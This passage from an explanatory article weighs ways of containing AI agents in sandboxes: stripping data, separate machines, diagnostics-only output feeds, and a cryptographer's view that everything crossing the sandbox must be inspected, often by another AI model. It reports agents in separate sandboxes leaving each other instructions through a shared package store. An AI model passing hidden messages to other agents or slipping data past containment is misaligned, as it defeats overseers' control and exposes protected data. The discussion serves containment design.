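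It does not work when the job needs the secret data itself, as with research on patient records. The operator can still remove names and any columns the job does not use, or supply fewer records. These steps reduce what a leak could reveal, though even a single diagnosis may be sensitive.

Giving each agent its own physical machine removes the channels through shared processors and memory, but it is expensive if the machines are often idle. It also doesn't stop a job from sending data to its own agent, or close channels through any services that the machines share. Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI left each other instructions in a shared store of software packages. Separate machines would not have prevented that if they had still used the same store.

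Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers sandboxes necessary but "only a very small part of the solution". He agrees with security specialists that AI companies have not contained their agents properly, so recent failures don't show whether good containment would work. But he thinks useful agents need a lot of information, and he compares a sandbox that lets it through to a prison with strong walls and an open front gate. Someone has to inspect everything that enters or leaves the sandbox. Agents produce too much data for people to read, so another AI model has to inspect it, and the operator has to trust that model.

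This objection is weaker against a diagnostics-only sandbox, because the gate lets little through. If the feed contains only fixed codes and rounded figures, an operator can count the possible readings and does not need a model to judge what they mean. Free-text logs bring the problem back, because something has to interpret them. Green's point about usefulness still stands, and it limits what work can be done in such a sandbox. An agent can test a finished program on protected data with little more than error codes, but it could hardly do open-ended research that way.
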